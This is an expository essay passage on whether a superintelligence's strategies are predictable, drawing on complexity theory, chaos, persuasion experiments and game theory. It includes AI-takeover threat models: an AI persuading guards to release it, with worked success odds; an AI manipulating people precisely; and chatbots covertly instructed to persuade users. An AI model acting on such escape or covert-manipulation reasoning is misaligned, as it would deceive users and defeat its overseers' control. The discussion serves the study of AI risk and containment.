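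But the forecast is narrow. Physicists have made gold from other metals in particle accelerators, which do change the nucleus, so someone whose fortune depended on gold staying scarce would need to rule out much more than chemical methods.

Another reply uses the Fermi paradox, the puzzle of why people see no sign of alien civilisations in such a large, old universe. If undiscovered physics allowed faster-than-light travel to new places, it would be harder to explain why nobody has arrived. Suppose someone thinks there is a 50 per cent chance that such travel is possible, and that the chance of seeing no visitors is 90 per cent if it is impossible and 60 per cent if it is possible. Having seen none, they should lower their estimate to 40 per cent. LessWrong therefore calls this evidence weak. It also has little bearing on dangers on Earth, since an agent could do great harm here without any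 technology visible from another star.

Both replies concern the laws of nature, but a strategy can surprise people without using any new law. The engineers who built the first transistor in 1947 relied on quantum mechanics that physicists had worked out about twenty years earlier. Surprising chess moves are also unforeseen consequences of known rules. The "known domain" reply therefore holds only to the extent that people know what follows from the laws they have.

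### Two assumptions that failed

Computer science problems are a good test of this because their rules are fully known. The 3SUM problem is to decide whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero, as −7, 2 and 5 do in the list −7, 1, 2, 5, 9. The textbook method takes about n² steps for n numbers. The all-pairs shortest paths problem (APSP) is to find the length of the shortest route between every pair of points in a network. The textbook method takes about n³ steps for n points.

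Decades of work improved on these methods only by factors that grow more slowly than any power of n. Many researchers came to assume that no method could lower the exponents 2 and 3 by any fixed amount, and they used this assumption to argue that many other problems were also hard. In February 2026, *Preprocessed 3SUM for Unknown Universes with Subquadratic Space* (Kirkpatrick, Kuszmaul and colleagues) called the 3SUM assumption "central" to its field and the problem a "long-standing barrier".

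Eight months later, a co-author of that paper helped refute it. *Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) gave methods that take about n^1.9992 steps for 3SUM and n^2.9995 for APSP. Claude, an AI model made by Anthropic, discovered the underlying algorithm and verified the main results with a proof checker. Alman and Vassilevska Williams simplified and extended the algorithm.

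The evidence for the assumptions had been thin. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (2026), a post by the computer scientist William Gasarch on the blog Computational Complexity, includes his notes from about two years earlier on why he believed them. His reasons were his own opinion and the fact that many people had tried and failed to find faster methods. He wished for a theorem showing that a faster method for 3SUM would have major consequences for a very large class of other problems.

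Researchers had proved limits only for restricted kinds of method. For example, any method that learns about the list only by testing certain sums of three numbers needs about n² tests. These proofs still hold, but they don't cover the new method, which converts the numbers into a network and counts triangles in it with matrix multiplication. Like the tic-tac-toe program with the radio, the new method does something outside the rules people had assumed when they established the limit.

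Anyone making the "known domain" reply therefore needs to distinguish what a tested theory rules out from what people have merely failed to do. A tested theory supports the forecast about lead and gold, whereas the forecast about 3SUM relied mostly on failed attempts. Some important defences are more like 3SUM. Much of today's encryption is secure only if nobody can find a fast way to solve certain mathematical problems, and no one has proved that such a way does not exist. The complexity theorist Scott Aaronson (2026), in *HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT HOLY SHIT*, predicted that some of the algorithms now emerging from AI research will break encryption systems in use.

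Even so, this was a mild surprise, because researchers had raised the possibility of a faster method and judged it unlikely, like the gambler who thought of 00 and dismissed it. It was also not a case of strong uncontainability. The algorithm adapts one that Don Coppersmith published in 1982, which used an identity of Arnold Schönhage's from 1981. Alman and Vassilevska Williams had tried similar approaches with other identities and failed, but once they had Claude's algorithm they could work out why it succeeded.

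The exponents also changed very little. If each method's step count were exactly the given power of n, the new 3SUM method would save about 1 per cent of the steps on a list of a million numbers. To halve the steps, the list would need about 10³⁷⁶ numbers, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Even a small safety margin would have protected anyone who relied on the old assumption in practice.

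However, a small first improvement can be followed by larger ones. By October 11, Big O Speedrun, a website that tracks such records, listed a computer-verified method for 3SUM with an exponent of 1.962. By the same rough calculation, this would cut the work on a million numbers by about 40 per cent.

A larger change came in methods for computing the Fourier transform, a basic tool of signal processing. The standard method takes about n log n steps for n data points. On October 6, OpenAI published a method that lowered the exponent on the logarithm from 1 by only about 10⁻¹³. Aaronson (2026), in *The Mathocalypse*, did not expect anyone to use it in practice any time soon. Seven weeks later, OpenAI had lowered the exponent to about a half. When n is a million, the base-2 logarithm is about 20 and its square root about 4.5, so the number of steps would fall by a factor of more than four, again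 ignoring constants.

OpenAI also proved that no circuit made of basic linear operations could do significantly better. This kind of limit applies to a superintelligence too, if it uses such a circuit. In the same week, OpenAI proved that the exponent for multiplying matrices is exactly 9/4. Aaronson had often heard colleagues say they were extremely confident that it was 2, which would have allowed faster methods. Experts can therefore overestimate or underestimate what a very capable agent could do.

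When one assumption fails, beliefs about related problems may still hold. In late October OpenAI also refuted the exponential-time hypothesis, which concerns 3-SAT, the problem of whether some choice of true and false values satisfies a certain kind of logical formula. Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) explains that the new algorithm gives no improvement for some related problems, such as finding the shortest tour of a set of cities. Gasarch suggested replacing the 3SUM assumption with a weaker one, that no method can get the exponent below 1.5, though he joked that AI would eventually refute that too.

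Mathematics also differs from most domains in that a computer can check a proof nobody understands. In October, OpenAI released a proof of the Unique Games Conjecture, which concerns the difficulty of finding approximate solutions, and a proof checker certified it. Aaronson reported in *Shtetl-Optimized* that Dana Moshkovitz, a complexity theorist who had worked on the conjecture for years, described the construction as "some alien craziness". Someone reviewing a superintelligence's plan for a factory or an election would have no such checker.

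But without a checker, AI may also find it harder to discover surprising strategies. In *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, Kapoor, Bommasani and Narayanan (2026) see a "growing chasm" between AI's performance on tasks with easily verified answers and on open-ended ones. If they are right, anyone judging from results like the one on 3SUM would overestimate how readily current systems could find new strategies in politics or war.

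### Precautions without a complete list

Yampolskiy's conclusion that AI can never be completely safe doesn't follow from his proof alone, because a person can be safe without predicting every decision. The casino, for example, is safe from losing more than its maximum bet. He also has to assume that no one can be certain of limits on what a superintelligence can affect, which is plausible in an open domain. But engineers can't guarantee that a bridge is completely safe either, so the useful question is how much risk remains and whether people should accept it.

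Yampolskiy also quotes a legal scholar's worry that the law can't properly deter harms when AI is unpredictable. Some rules can work without anyone predicting specific harms. Aguirre proposes strict liability for developers of AI that is highly autonomous, general and intelligent, so they would have to pay for damage whether or not they could have foreseen it. He also proposes legal caps on the computing power used to train and run AI. Liability gives developers a reason to be careful, but it is little use after a catastrophe that leaves no court to enforce it. A cap applies before any harm occurs, though someone still has to judge how much computing power is dangerous.

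Yudkowsky and his co-author Nate Soares conclude instead, on If Anyone Builds It, that if people can foresee that a superintelligence will bring about the outcome it aims for, and that this outcome is bad for them, listing a few more ways it could do so would not help much. This applies Vingean uncertainty to the danger argument, which then depends almost entirely on the premise about the superintelligence's aims. The same reasoning would predict a good outcome from a superintelligence with good aims. It also assumes that the agent is much better than everyone else at steering the world, whereas Stockfish has an advantage only at chess.

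Kapoor and colleagues put more weight on what happens after a defence fails. They favour a broad range of defences, of which aligning AI systems with human aims is only one, and call societal resilience "the most neglected component today". Resilience is a society's ability to keep working through a shock and recover from it. Because they expect highly capable models to remain widely available, they want protections that do not depend on every model being safe.

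They also argue that the pace of human and organisational change will limit how fast AI affects society. For example, AI might design a drug quickly, but clinical trials would still take years. Similar delays could give people time to notice a harmful strategy, if it has to pass through such institutions.

The claim that resilience is neglected is hard to assess. Woollaston (2026), in *AI resilience is the latest buzzword, but what does it actually mean?*, reports that UK searches for "AI resilience" rose by 4,500 per cent in a year and that the OpenAI Foundation has committed $25 billion to "societal resilience in the age of AI". The idea therefore has attention and promised funding, but the promises may not produce working defences, and resilience could still receive less than it needs.

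Resilience avoids part of the danger argument because it doesn't require a complete list of threats. A hospital with its own generator can keep operating after a power cut, whether the cause was a storm, a cyberattack or something nobody had imagined. Its managers still need some foresight, because they have to know that the hospital depends on electricity and decide how many days of fuel to store. But it's much easier to list what a hospital needs than to list everything that could take those things away.

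In *AI as Normal Technology*, a 2025 essay published by the Knight First Amendment Institute, Narayanan and Kapoor make resilience the main approach to catastrophic risks. They accept that foresight has limits, and say it would have been futile to try to predict electricity or computers at the start of the Industrial Revolution. However, they expect AI to transform society over decades, reject scenarios of sudden takeoff, and consider the usual concept of superintelligence incoherent. Their case for resilience therefore assumes slower change than the danger argument does.

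Resilience is less reliable against an agent that looks for weaknesses. Suppose the hospital has three generators, each with a 10 per cent chance of failing in an emergency. If the failures are independent, the chance that all three fail is only 0.1 per cent. But if the generators share a flaw, an attacker who knows about it can disable all three at once. The hospital could buy generators of different designs, so an attacker would need to find several flaws. This helps even if nobody at the hospital knows what the flaws are.

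Recovery also requires that people survive and remain free to act. A society can learn from a blackout and build a better grid, but it cannot recover from extinction, or from permanently losing control to an agent that prevents it from rebuilding. Precautions against such harms have to work the first time, by shaping the agent's goals, limiting its abilities, or keeping anyone from building it.

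## What a superintelligence could not predict either

People don't need precautions against plans that would fail no matter who tried them. In one story about advanced AI, an isolated system says something that slightly changes the tone of voice its listener uses with the next person they meet. This starts a chain of events too complicated for any human to follow, which ends with tiny factories that can kill everyone. *AI Safety Arguments Affected by Chaos* (2023), a page from the research group AI Impacts, calls such a plan ridiculous because it relies on an event that no intelligence could predict.

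### Chaos and the forecast horizon

A system is chaotic if small errors in what a forecaster knows about its present state grow exponentially over time. This can happen even if the system follows exact laws and nothing in it is random. Suppose a forecaster measures the present state with an error δ, and errors grow at a rate λ. After a time t, the error in the forecast is about δe^(λt). If the largest error the forecaster can tolerate is Δ, the forecast stays useful until

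T = (1/λ) ln(Δ/δ)

This time is the forecast horizon. Because of the logarithm, even enormous improvements in measurement extend it only a little.

For example, suppose errors in a temperature forecast double every day, which makes λ about 0.69 per day. A forecaster who starts with an error of 0.1°C and can tolerate 3.2°C has a horizon of five days, because five doublings turn 0.1 into 3.2. An instrument a thousand times more precise would add about ten days, because ten doublings multiply an error by 1,024. To add ten more, the forecaster would need an instrument a million times more precise than the original. A faster computer would not extend the horizon once the forecaster could solve the equations accurately.

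*Limits of the Technological Singularity* (2020) tests this on a simple rule that squares the last number and subtracts 1.9 every second. If the numbers are positions in metres and the first measurement is wrong by the width of an atom, the forecast fails after 49 seconds. With a measurement a million times more accurate, it fails after 74 seconds. But anyone can predict that the number will stay between −2 and 2, and a better measurement hardly improves that forecast.

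The paper concludes that superintelligent machines may be only marginally better than people at predicting and planning. This doesn't follow, because people's forecasts are often far worse than the best possible ones. The paper also concedes that small advantages can matter a great deal. A machine that could predict the stock market five seconds further ahead than its rivals could dominate trading.

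Its other evidence comes from chess. Stockfish was about as likely to find the best move after examining 8 million positions as after examining a billion. The "best" move was the one Stockfish itself chose after searching for about four hours. This shows that one program gained little from searching longer, but a different program could still play better. AlphaZero, which evaluates positions with a neural network, had already beaten Stockfish decisively in a 1,000-game match.

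### The limit on weather forecasts

In *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience*, Heninger and Johnson (2023) argued that chaos would limit the forecasts of even an agent with unlimited thinking power, as long as it had to obey the laws of physics. Their main example was the weather. They wrote that after about ten days, detailed simulations predict it less accurately than historical averages do. Better instruments could push this limit back, but heat and quantum effects leave some uncertainty in any measurement.

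The weather may be even harder to predict than the formula suggests, because errors in small features grow faster than errors in large ones. Suppose errors take eight days to spread from storms to whole weather systems, four days from clouds to storms, two days from gusts to clouds, and half as long again at each smaller scale. An error would then reach whole weather systems within 16 days, however small it was at first. *Missing the Butterfly and Predicting the Past* (Hassanzadeh, Li and colleagues, 2026) calls this the "real" butterfly effect. In an ordinary chaotic system, better measurements can always extend the forecast, but here they can't extend it past a fixed limit.

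Researchers disagree about how far ahead weather can be predicted. In *Atmospheric Predictability Beyond 30 Days with Machine Learning*, Vonich and Hakim (2025) used GraphCast, Google DeepMind's AI weather model, to make forecasts from 732 starting times in 2020. They repeatedly adjusted the starting conditions to make each forecast match the weather that followed. The adjustments were about as large as the usual errors in weather records, yet they cut the forecast error at ten days by 86 per cent. A smaller set of 61 forecasts kept some skill for 33 days, about twice the usual estimate of the limit.

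However, Vonich and Hakim could find these starting conditions only because they knew the later weather. A superintelligence making a real forecast would have to find them without that information. Some of the adjustments also seem to have corrected flaws in GraphCast itself. When they used the same starting conditions in another AI model, Pangu-Weather, the error at four days fell by only 21 per cent, compared with 62 per cent in GraphCast.

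AI weather models may also make the atmosphere look more predictable than it is. They learn from records that leave out small, fast features, so they don't reproduce the rapid growth of errors that starts in those features. *Butterfly Effect and the Kinetic Energy Cascade* (2026) reports the same weakness in four newer models that forecast probabilities. Hassanzadeh and colleagues think this omission also explains why AI models forecast so well. A version of Pangu-Weather that advances a day at a time gave useful forecasts for 9.3 days. A version that advances an hour at a time came closer to showing the butterfly effect, but its forecasts were useful for only 2.0 days.

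A superintelligence might therefore forecast large weather patterns for a month rather than two weeks. That would be valuable, but not enough for a plan that depends on the exact weather several years from now.

### Are people chaotic?

Most long chains of events also involve human decisions. Heninger and Johnson think chaos in the brain probably makes some important aspects of human behaviour unpredictable. If so, a superintelligence would find it harder to manipulate people precisely over long periods.

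AI Impacts' *Chaos in Humans* (2023) sets out the evidence on chaos in nerve cells. The equations that describe electrical signals in a squid's giant nerve fibre can produce steady, regular or chaotic behaviour. Experiments on the fibre show similar patterns, though some used conditions far from those in a living animal. In one small network of guinea pig neurons, the behaviour was clearly chaotic, and errors doubled every 5 to 10 milliseconds.

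Brains can also switch between order and chaos. When a light flashes fewer than nine times a second, the retina responds to every flash in the same way. Above nine flashes a second, its pattern of response repeats every two flashes, and above twelve, every four. Above fifteen, the response becomes chaotic. In rabbits, activity in the part of the brain that handles smell is normally chaotic, but becomes regular when the rabbit recognises a smell.

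The evidence about whole brains is weaker. Researchers disagree about whether recordings of normal brain activity show chaos or just noise. Epileptic seizures are clearly chaotic, and forecast errors double every 0.3 to 0.5 seconds. At that rate, measuring a brain a thousand times more precisely would extend the forecast by only three to five seconds.

AI Impacts acknowledges this does not show that people are unpredictable in general. Some human behaviour is easy to predict long in advance. Nobody has shown that chaos continues through every level from atoms up to behaviour, and Heninger and Johnson knew of no evidence that the human brain amplifies quantum effects. If chaos stops at some level in between, the small errors could average out, as the chaotic motions of air molecules do in a room at a steady temperature.

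Chaos could still prevent a superintelligence from manipulating someone by trying a thousand speeches on a copy of their brain and choosing the one that works. If the relevant parts of the brain are chaotic, the copy would stop matching the person within about a second. But the agent might not need an exact match. If slightly different copies agreed to a request 900 times out of 1,000, it could estimate that the real person would probably agree too. This would work only if the agent could make good enough copies and the probabilities were stable, and AI Impacts doubts both.

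### Acting without a long forecast

Heninger and Johnson accept that the statistics of a simple chaotic system can be predictable even when its exact behaviour is not. Nobody can say whether it will rain in London on a particular day next July, but July will almost certainly be warmer than January. In some chaotic systems, even the averages change unpredictably or depend on tiny differences in how the system started.

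Several readers commenting on *Superintelligence Is Not Omniscience* at LessWrong replied that an agent can often do without a forecast. People deal with chaotic weather partly by preparing for whatever comes. A farmer with a deep well, for example, doesn't need to know when it will rain. One reader noted that expert pinball players try to keep the ball where they can control it and away from the more chaotic parts of the table. A capable planner would similarly choose plans that don't depend on unpredictable events.

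Another reader argued that chaotic systems are easy to steer, because small inputs have large effects. In the temperature example, an error of 0.1°C grows to 0.2°C in a day. An agent that could measure the temperature every day and nudge it by 0.2°C could keep it near a target indefinitely, even though the agent could never forecast more than five days ahead. The agent would lose control if it lost contact with the system for more than five days.

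This sort of steering has worked in simulations. *Quest for an efficient mathematical and computational method* (2024) describes a 2022 proposal by Miyoshi and Sun to add small disturbances to a simulated chaotic system frequently, changing their direction as the system evolves. But real weather is much harder to steer. According to *Convex Optimization of Initial Perturbations toward Quantitative Weather Control* (2024), nobody had managed to control real severe weather. *Data-driven Exploration of Tropical Cyclone's Controllability* (2025) reports that researchers could not reliably find small disturbances that exploited chaos, even in experiments on simulated tropical cyclones with a perfect model.

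AI Impacts says that to steer a chaotic system, an agent must also be able to send the same kind of signal as the disturbances that chaos amplifies, before the errors grow too large. If atomic noise inside a brain affects behaviour, the agent would have to send precise signals into the brain more than once a second. If the important disturbances come from outside, such as what a person sees and hears, ordinary conversation might be enough. But people can correct their own course, and one LessWrong reader pointed out that even less intelligent agents can cancel a small push if they react faster.

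The computer scientists Boaz Barak and Ben Edelman used a related argument to suggest that humans with narrow AI tools could compete with a superintelligence. They think intelligence matters less for long-term goals, where detailed prediction fails. As evidence, they cite Swedish data in which doctors, lawyers and economists had higher cognitive ability than mayors, members of parliament and chief executives. AI Impacts doubts their conclusion, because intelligence still helps people find good rules of thumb in a chaotic world. The Swedish data might show only that leaders need other qualities, such as charisma.

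So chaos rules out plans that need a long, exact forecast and leave no chance to correct mistakes. It still allows plans that rely on an unfamiliar but dependable fact, just as someone who can't forecast the weather can still build an air conditioner that cools a house. Plans that rely on such facts are the kind that make an agent strongly uncontainable.

### Why thinking cannot replace data

A forecaster can also fail because it has too few observations, even when the system is not chaotic. *Don't Fear the Reaper* (Benthall, 2015) uses this point against Bostrom's argument that an AI could rapidly make itself superintelligent. Bostrom describes the speed of self-improvement as the effort put into it divided by the resistance to it. Intelligence grows exponentially if resistance stays constant while a smarter system applies more effort, but growth may be only linear if resistance also rises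 with intelligence.

Benthall argued that resistance would be high for prediction, which an agent needs for almost everything else. He modelled prediction with Bayes' rule:

P(H|D) = P(D|H) P(H) / P(D)

Here P(H) is the prior, the probability the agent gives to a hypothesis H before seeing the data D, and P(H|D) is the probability it gives afterwards. An agent can improve its predictions by calculating more accurately or faster, starting with a better prior, or getting better data. A calculation cannot become more accurate once it is exact, and the hardware limits its speed. The agent has no intelligent way to choose a better prior without using data. Better data can always help, but the agent has to get it from the world.

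Suppose a coin lands heads either 60 or 40 per cent of the time, and both are equally likely at first. After five heads and two tails, the correct probability that the coin favours heads is about 77 per cent. A superintelligence that knew nothing else about the coin could not improve on this by thinking longer, whereas a child could almost certainly find out which way the coin is biased by tossing it another thousand times.

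The argument is sound for an agent that can only modify itself, but an agent with internet access could also gather data. For example, it could send two different messages to a thousand people each. If 100 responded to the first and 150 to the second, it would have good evidence that the second worked better. Benthall accepted that nobody can say how hard it is to get more data without knowing the agent's environment, and thought that concern about AI should focus on who can access and store data.

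Existing data may also contain a lot that people have missed. Claude's method for 3SUM, for example, needed no new observations. The limits on accuracy and speed that Benthall describes exist, but they could be far above human ability. His argument is strongest where observations take time, as in clinical trials.

### Persuasion without exact prediction

An agent that wants to influence a large number of people can rely on average effects. Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026), in *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, ran four experiments with 6,923 people and nearly 19,000 conversations. In the first three, people rated their agreement with a UK policy from 0 to 100, discussed it by text with a human or an AI, and rated it again. A control group chatted about something non-political. Compared with that group, the average changes towards the persuader's position were:

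| Persuader | Change in agreement, in points |
|---|---|
| Random members of the public | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top performers from a persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite competitive debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after coaching | 9.7 |
| AI | About 13 |

The debaters chose the topics, did about eight hours of paid research and could win up to £1,000. For coaching, they practised against the AI that had beaten them and saw what it would have said in their place. The AI still beat them after this, but when the researchers made it write as briefly and slowly as a debater, it did no better than the coached debaters.

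The AI's advantage seems to have come mostly from how much information it supplied. It made about 37 checkable claims per conversation at full speed and about 12 when slowed down. Across the groups, the size of the effect was closely correlated with the number of claims, and inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones. The AI did not need to predict exactly how a particular person would respond.

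In the fourth experiment, people could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children. Compared with a control conversation, the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence and professional canvassers increased it by 6.6 pence. With a thousand similar people, the AI would probably raise about £213 more than the control, even if it could not predict who would give.

Five to ten months later, the AI's effect on attitudes had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9 among the people who answered again, and its effect on a new donation was no longer detectable. This could happen without chaos, because people forget arguments and hear new ones. But an agent that wanted lasting influence would probably have to keep talking to people.

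Persuading people secretly may be difficult. In *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026) gave 3,160 people a chatbot for everyday tasks. After four weeks, they secretly instructed some of the chatbots to argue against their user's view of universal basic income whenever the subject came up naturally. Eight weeks of this changed attitudes by 0.034 standard deviations. Another group had a single, openly persuasive conversation at the end, which changed attitudes by 0.36 standard deviations. These effects were equivalent to changes of about 1 and 21 percentage points in support for a payment of $1,500 a month.

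The main problem was that the secretly persuasive chatbot often had no opportunity to bring up basic income. Four in ten people who used it never saw it mention the subject, even after the researchers added features to encourage conversations about economics. When it did, it typically wrote about 54 words on basic income, compared with 212 in the open conversation. Users also rated it as more biased than the ordinary chatbot and were less willing to keep using it.

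A determined company might do better, because the researchers told the chatbot to be restrained and did not train it to persuade. A superintelligence might also find better arguments or openings. Even an effect of 1 percentage point would be 100,000 people in an electorate of 10 million, though the experiment was too small to rule out no effect on that question.

Knowing how people respond on average is less useful when a plan depends on one person. Suppose an AI has an argument that persuades one guard in ten to let it out. If it needs a particular guard to agree, it will probably fail. If any of 30 guards will do and they respond independently, it has about a 96 per cent chance of succeeding. But it may have to approach many guards before one agrees, and any of them could report it.

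## Whether agents that predict one another can still be surprised

An AI that tries to persuade a guard is predicting someone less capable than itself. Predicting another superintelligence would be harder, because the rival would be predicting it in turn. In the mutual-prediction counterargument, each agent models the others and works out its best reply to what they will probably do, knowing that they are doing the same. If a rival has foreseen an agent's plan, the agent changes the plan, and the rival changes its forecast. On this argument, the revisions continue until every agent's forecast matches what the others intend to do, and after that no move surprises anyone.

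Two agents can sometimes predict each other perfectly. Suppose two ice-cream sellers share a beach, and each one's most profitable price is £1 plus half of the other's price. A seller who expects the other to charge £4 would charge £3. The other can foresee this and would charge £2.50, to which the best reply is £2.25, and so on. The prices approach £2, and if both sellers charge £2, neither wants to change. Two sellers who know this can go straight to £2 without ever having met. Meulemans, Nasser and colleagues (2025), in *Embedded Universal Predictive Intelligence*, call this kind of agreement "consistent mutual prediction" and prove that some idealised agents can reach it.

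The argument assumes that the agents are about equally capable and know the same options. Two copies of Stockfish might predict each other's moves, but an amateur watching the game could not. So superintelligences could surprise people even if they could not surprise one another. The argument also doesn't cover a strategy that, like the air conditioner, depends on facts only one agent knows. And in some games, the reasoning never reaches a stable answer, even between equals with the same knowledge.

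### Holmes and Moriarty

In Arthur Conan Doyle's story "The Final Problem", Sherlock Holmes flees London by train with his enemy Moriarty in pursuit. Holmes can go to Dover and escape to the continent, or get off at Canterbury, the only stop on the way. If both men choose the same station, Moriarty will kill Holmes.

The economist Oskar Morgenstern used this chase to criticise the assumption that people in an economy have perfect foresight. If Holmes expects Moriarty to go to Dover, he should get off at Canterbury. But Moriarty can foresee this and get off there too, so Holmes should go on to Dover. Moriarty can also foresee that, so Holmes is back where he started. Being cleverer doesn't help, because a cleverer Holmes would only repeat the same steps faster. Morgenstern concluded that they could not end the chain by knowing more, and that one of them would have to make an arbitrary decision.

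According to MacTutor, an online archive on the history of mathematics, Morgenstern's 1935 article on perfect foresight led the mathematician Eduard Čech to point him to a 1928 paper by John von Neumann. It dealt with zero-sum games, in which whatever one player wins the other loses. Von Neumann and Morgenstern went on to write *Theory of Games and Economic Behavior* (1944), which includes a solution to the chase. Futility Closet's *A Game Afoot* (2018) retells it. They scored each result from Moriarty's point of view:

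| | Holmes goes to Dover | Holmes gets off at Canterbury |
|---|---|---|
| Moriarty goes to Dover | 100 | 0 |
| Moriarty gets off at Canterbury | −50 | 100 |

Moriarty scores 100 for killing Holmes and loses 50 if Holmes reaches the continent. If Holmes gets off the train at Canterbury while Moriarty goes on to Dover, Holmes is alive but still in England, and Moriarty scores 0.

Their answer was that each man should choose at random, with specific probabilities. Suppose Moriarty goes to Dover with probability p. His expected score is 100p − 50(1 − p) if Holmes goes to Dover and 100(1 − p) if Holmes gets off at Canterbury. These are equal when p is 0.6, so Holmes then does equally well at either station and gains nothing by knowing p. By the same calculation, Holmes should get off at Canterbury with probability 0.6.

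The probability that the two men meet is then 0.6 × 0.4 + 0.4 × 0.6, or 48 per cent. In the story, Holmes gets off at Canterbury and watches Moriarty's train rush past towards Dover. This is the most likely of the four combinations, at 36 per cent.

### When every forecast is right and every move is a surprise

A player who chooses among actions at random with fixed probabilities is using a mixed strategy. A Nash equilibrium is a set of strategies, one for each player, in which no player can do better by changing only their own. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with finitely many players and actions has at least one equilibrium if players can use mixed strategies. The ice-cream sellers are in a Nash equilibrium when both charge £2, while Holmes and Moriarty have one only if they choose at random.

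The economist Yasuhiro Sakai treats their chase as a variant of a simpler game called matching pennies. Two players, A and B, each secretly turn a penny to heads or tails. If the pennies match, B pays A £1. If they differ, A pays B £1.

Suppose B plays heads with probability q. A can expect to win q − (1 − q) = 2q − 1 pounds by playing heads, and 1 − 2q pounds by playing tails. If q is above one half, A should always play heads, but B would then do better to switch to tails. If q is below one half, A should always play tails, and B would then do better to switch to heads. A has nothing to exploit only when q is exactly one half. The same reasoning applies to A's choices, so in the only Nash equilibrium both players choose heads half the time.

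Both forecasts are now exactly right. Each player knows the other's strategy, and knows that the other knows theirs. Yet each move still carries 1 bit of surprise, like a fair coin toss, and no Bayesian surprise. The counterargument is therefore right that the players have nothing left to learn about each other, but their moves remain unpredictable.

Players in conflict also have a reason to stay unpredictable. If B plays heads 60 per cent of the time and A knows it, A can play heads every time and gain an average of 20p a round. The order of the moves matters as well as their frequency. A player who alternates between heads and tails plays each half the time, but an opponent who spots the pattern can win every round. *The Anterior Insula Tracks Behavioral Entropy during an Interpersonal Competitive Game*, a brain-imaging study of people playing matching pennies, measures unpredictability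 as the entropy of a player's next choice given the recent ones. Alternation has zero entropy on this measure, and simple habits such as repeating a winning move and changing a losing one also score low.

In *Pupil Correlates of Decision Variables in Mice Playing a Competitive Mixed-Strategy Game*, researchers trained mice to play against a computer that predicted their choices. A mouse licked a spout on the left or right, and got water only if the computer had chosen the same side. The computer used the full record of the mouse's choices and rewards in that session to predict its next choice, then picked the other side, so a mouse with an obvious habit would have received little water.

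Randomness can protect a weak player from a much stronger one. Someone who tosses a fair coin to choose each move in matching pennies will break even on average against any opponent, including a superintelligence, as long as the opponent cannot see, predict or influence the coin. Similarly, if a guard who can watch only one of two doors tosses a coin to pick which, a burglar who knows everything about the guard's habits will still choose the watched door half the time. But this protects only against the options the guard knows about, and would not help if the building had a third door the guard didn't know about.

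### Learning to predict an opponent

The players discussed so far knew the rules and each other's payoffs, and could calculate an equilibrium before they began. Real-world agents would often have to learn how their rivals behave. *Rational Learning Leads to Nash Equilibrium* (Kalai and Lehrer, 1993) gives conditions under which they can do so.

Kalai and Lehrer considered players who repeat the same game forever. A strategy is a rule that covers every possible history of play, such as "copy whatever the other player did last time". Each player starts with a prior over the others' possible strategies, updates it with Bayes' rule after every round, and chooses the strategy with the highest expected payoff. Kalai and Lehrer proved that if the players' beliefs are compatible with the strategies they choose, their forecasts become accurate in the long run and they end up playing approximately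 as they would in a Nash equilibrium.

The simplest way to satisfy this condition is for the beliefs to contain a grain of truth, which means that they give some positive probability to what the other players actually do. This probability can be very small. Suppose A gives a probability of w to the strategy B is really using, and that this strategy involves no randomness. That part of A's belief predicts every one of B's moves correctly, so the probability A gives to B's whole sequence of moves is always at least w. A's total surprise over the entire game is then at most

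−log₂ w

If w is 1 in 1,024, this comes to 10 bits, even if the game never ends. If B's moves aren't random, each round in which A thought B's actual move no more than 50 per cent likely adds at least 1 bit to A's total surprise, so there can be at most ten such rounds. If B is tossing a coin, the tosses will surprise A for ever, but A's total surprise will exceed that of someone who knew B's strategy by no more than 10 bits.

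*Limit-Computable Grains of Truth for Arbitrary Computable Extensive-Form (Un)Known Games* (Wyeth, Hutter and colleagues, 2025) includes an example from Kalai and Lehrer based on the repeated prisoner's dilemma. In each round, each of two players does better by defecting, whatever the other does, but both do better if both cooperate than if both defect. Suppose each player believes that the other will either cooperate up to some round and then defect for ever, or never be the first to defect. Each also expects the other to respond to any defection by defecting for ever. The best reply is to cooperate until the other seems likely enough to defect soon, and then to defect first. This reply is one of the strategies each player thought the other might use, so their beliefs contain a grain of truth. In the end, the players either cooperate for ever or defect for ever, and both foresee it.

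However, the players learn to predict only what actually happens. Two countries that never attack each other may each predict the other's behaviour perfectly for a century and still be wrong about how it would respond to an attack.

### Replies that no one expected

Giving some probability to every possible strategy would guarantee a player a grain of truth, but no player can do this, because for any forecasting method there is an opponent that always makes the move that the method gives a lower probability. Each player therefore has to leave some strategies out. *Prediction, Optimization, and Learning in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 1996) showed that the strategies left out often include the players' own best replies.

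He used matching pennies as an example. Suppose each player is certain that the other is doing one of three things: always playing heads, always playing tails, or tossing a fair coin every round. None of these strategies is a best reply to that belief, because a player who may discover that the other always plays heads needs a strategy that can exploit this. One best reply for A, who wants to match, is to copy B's first move in every later round. B, who wants to differ, can play the opposite of A's first move in every later round.

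If both start with heads, then in every later round A plays heads, B plays tails, and A loses. After seeing B play a head and then a tail, A rules out the two constant strategies and becomes certain that B is tossing a fair coin. However many tails follow, A still thinks the next one is only 50 per cent likely, and has no reason to stop playing heads, because every move does equally well against a fair coin. A's hypotheses never included B's actual strategy, so no amount of evidence can lead A to it.

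The list of strategies in this example is unrealistically short, but a longer list has the same problem. A player who can recognise more patterns needs a more complicated strategy to exploit them, and that strategy falls outside the longer list. A list that contained all the best replies would be too long for the players to learn from. Nachbar's result applies to lists that are "neutral", which roughly means that they treat both players alike, include simple variations of every strategy on them, and don't leave out strategies that involve no randomness. Nachbar (1997) concluded that if the players' beliefs are based on such lists, each player in many repeated games will choose a strategy that the other was certain would not be played. *Beliefs in Repeated Games* (Nachbar, 2003) extended this to more general conditions.

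Nachbar claimed only that caution and rationality are not enough to rule out failures of prediction, not that such failures are inevitable or even likely. In the example, tossing a coin is a best reply only for a player who gives zero probability to the other always playing heads or always playing tails. So the players can be in equilibrium if both start out certain that the other is tossing a coin. But this assumes that their beliefs agree before the game begins, and the counterargument was supposed to explain how agents come to agree. Wyeth and colleagues get around Nachbar's result for idealised agents with a hypothetical device called a reflective oracle.

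### Matching pennies for food and drink

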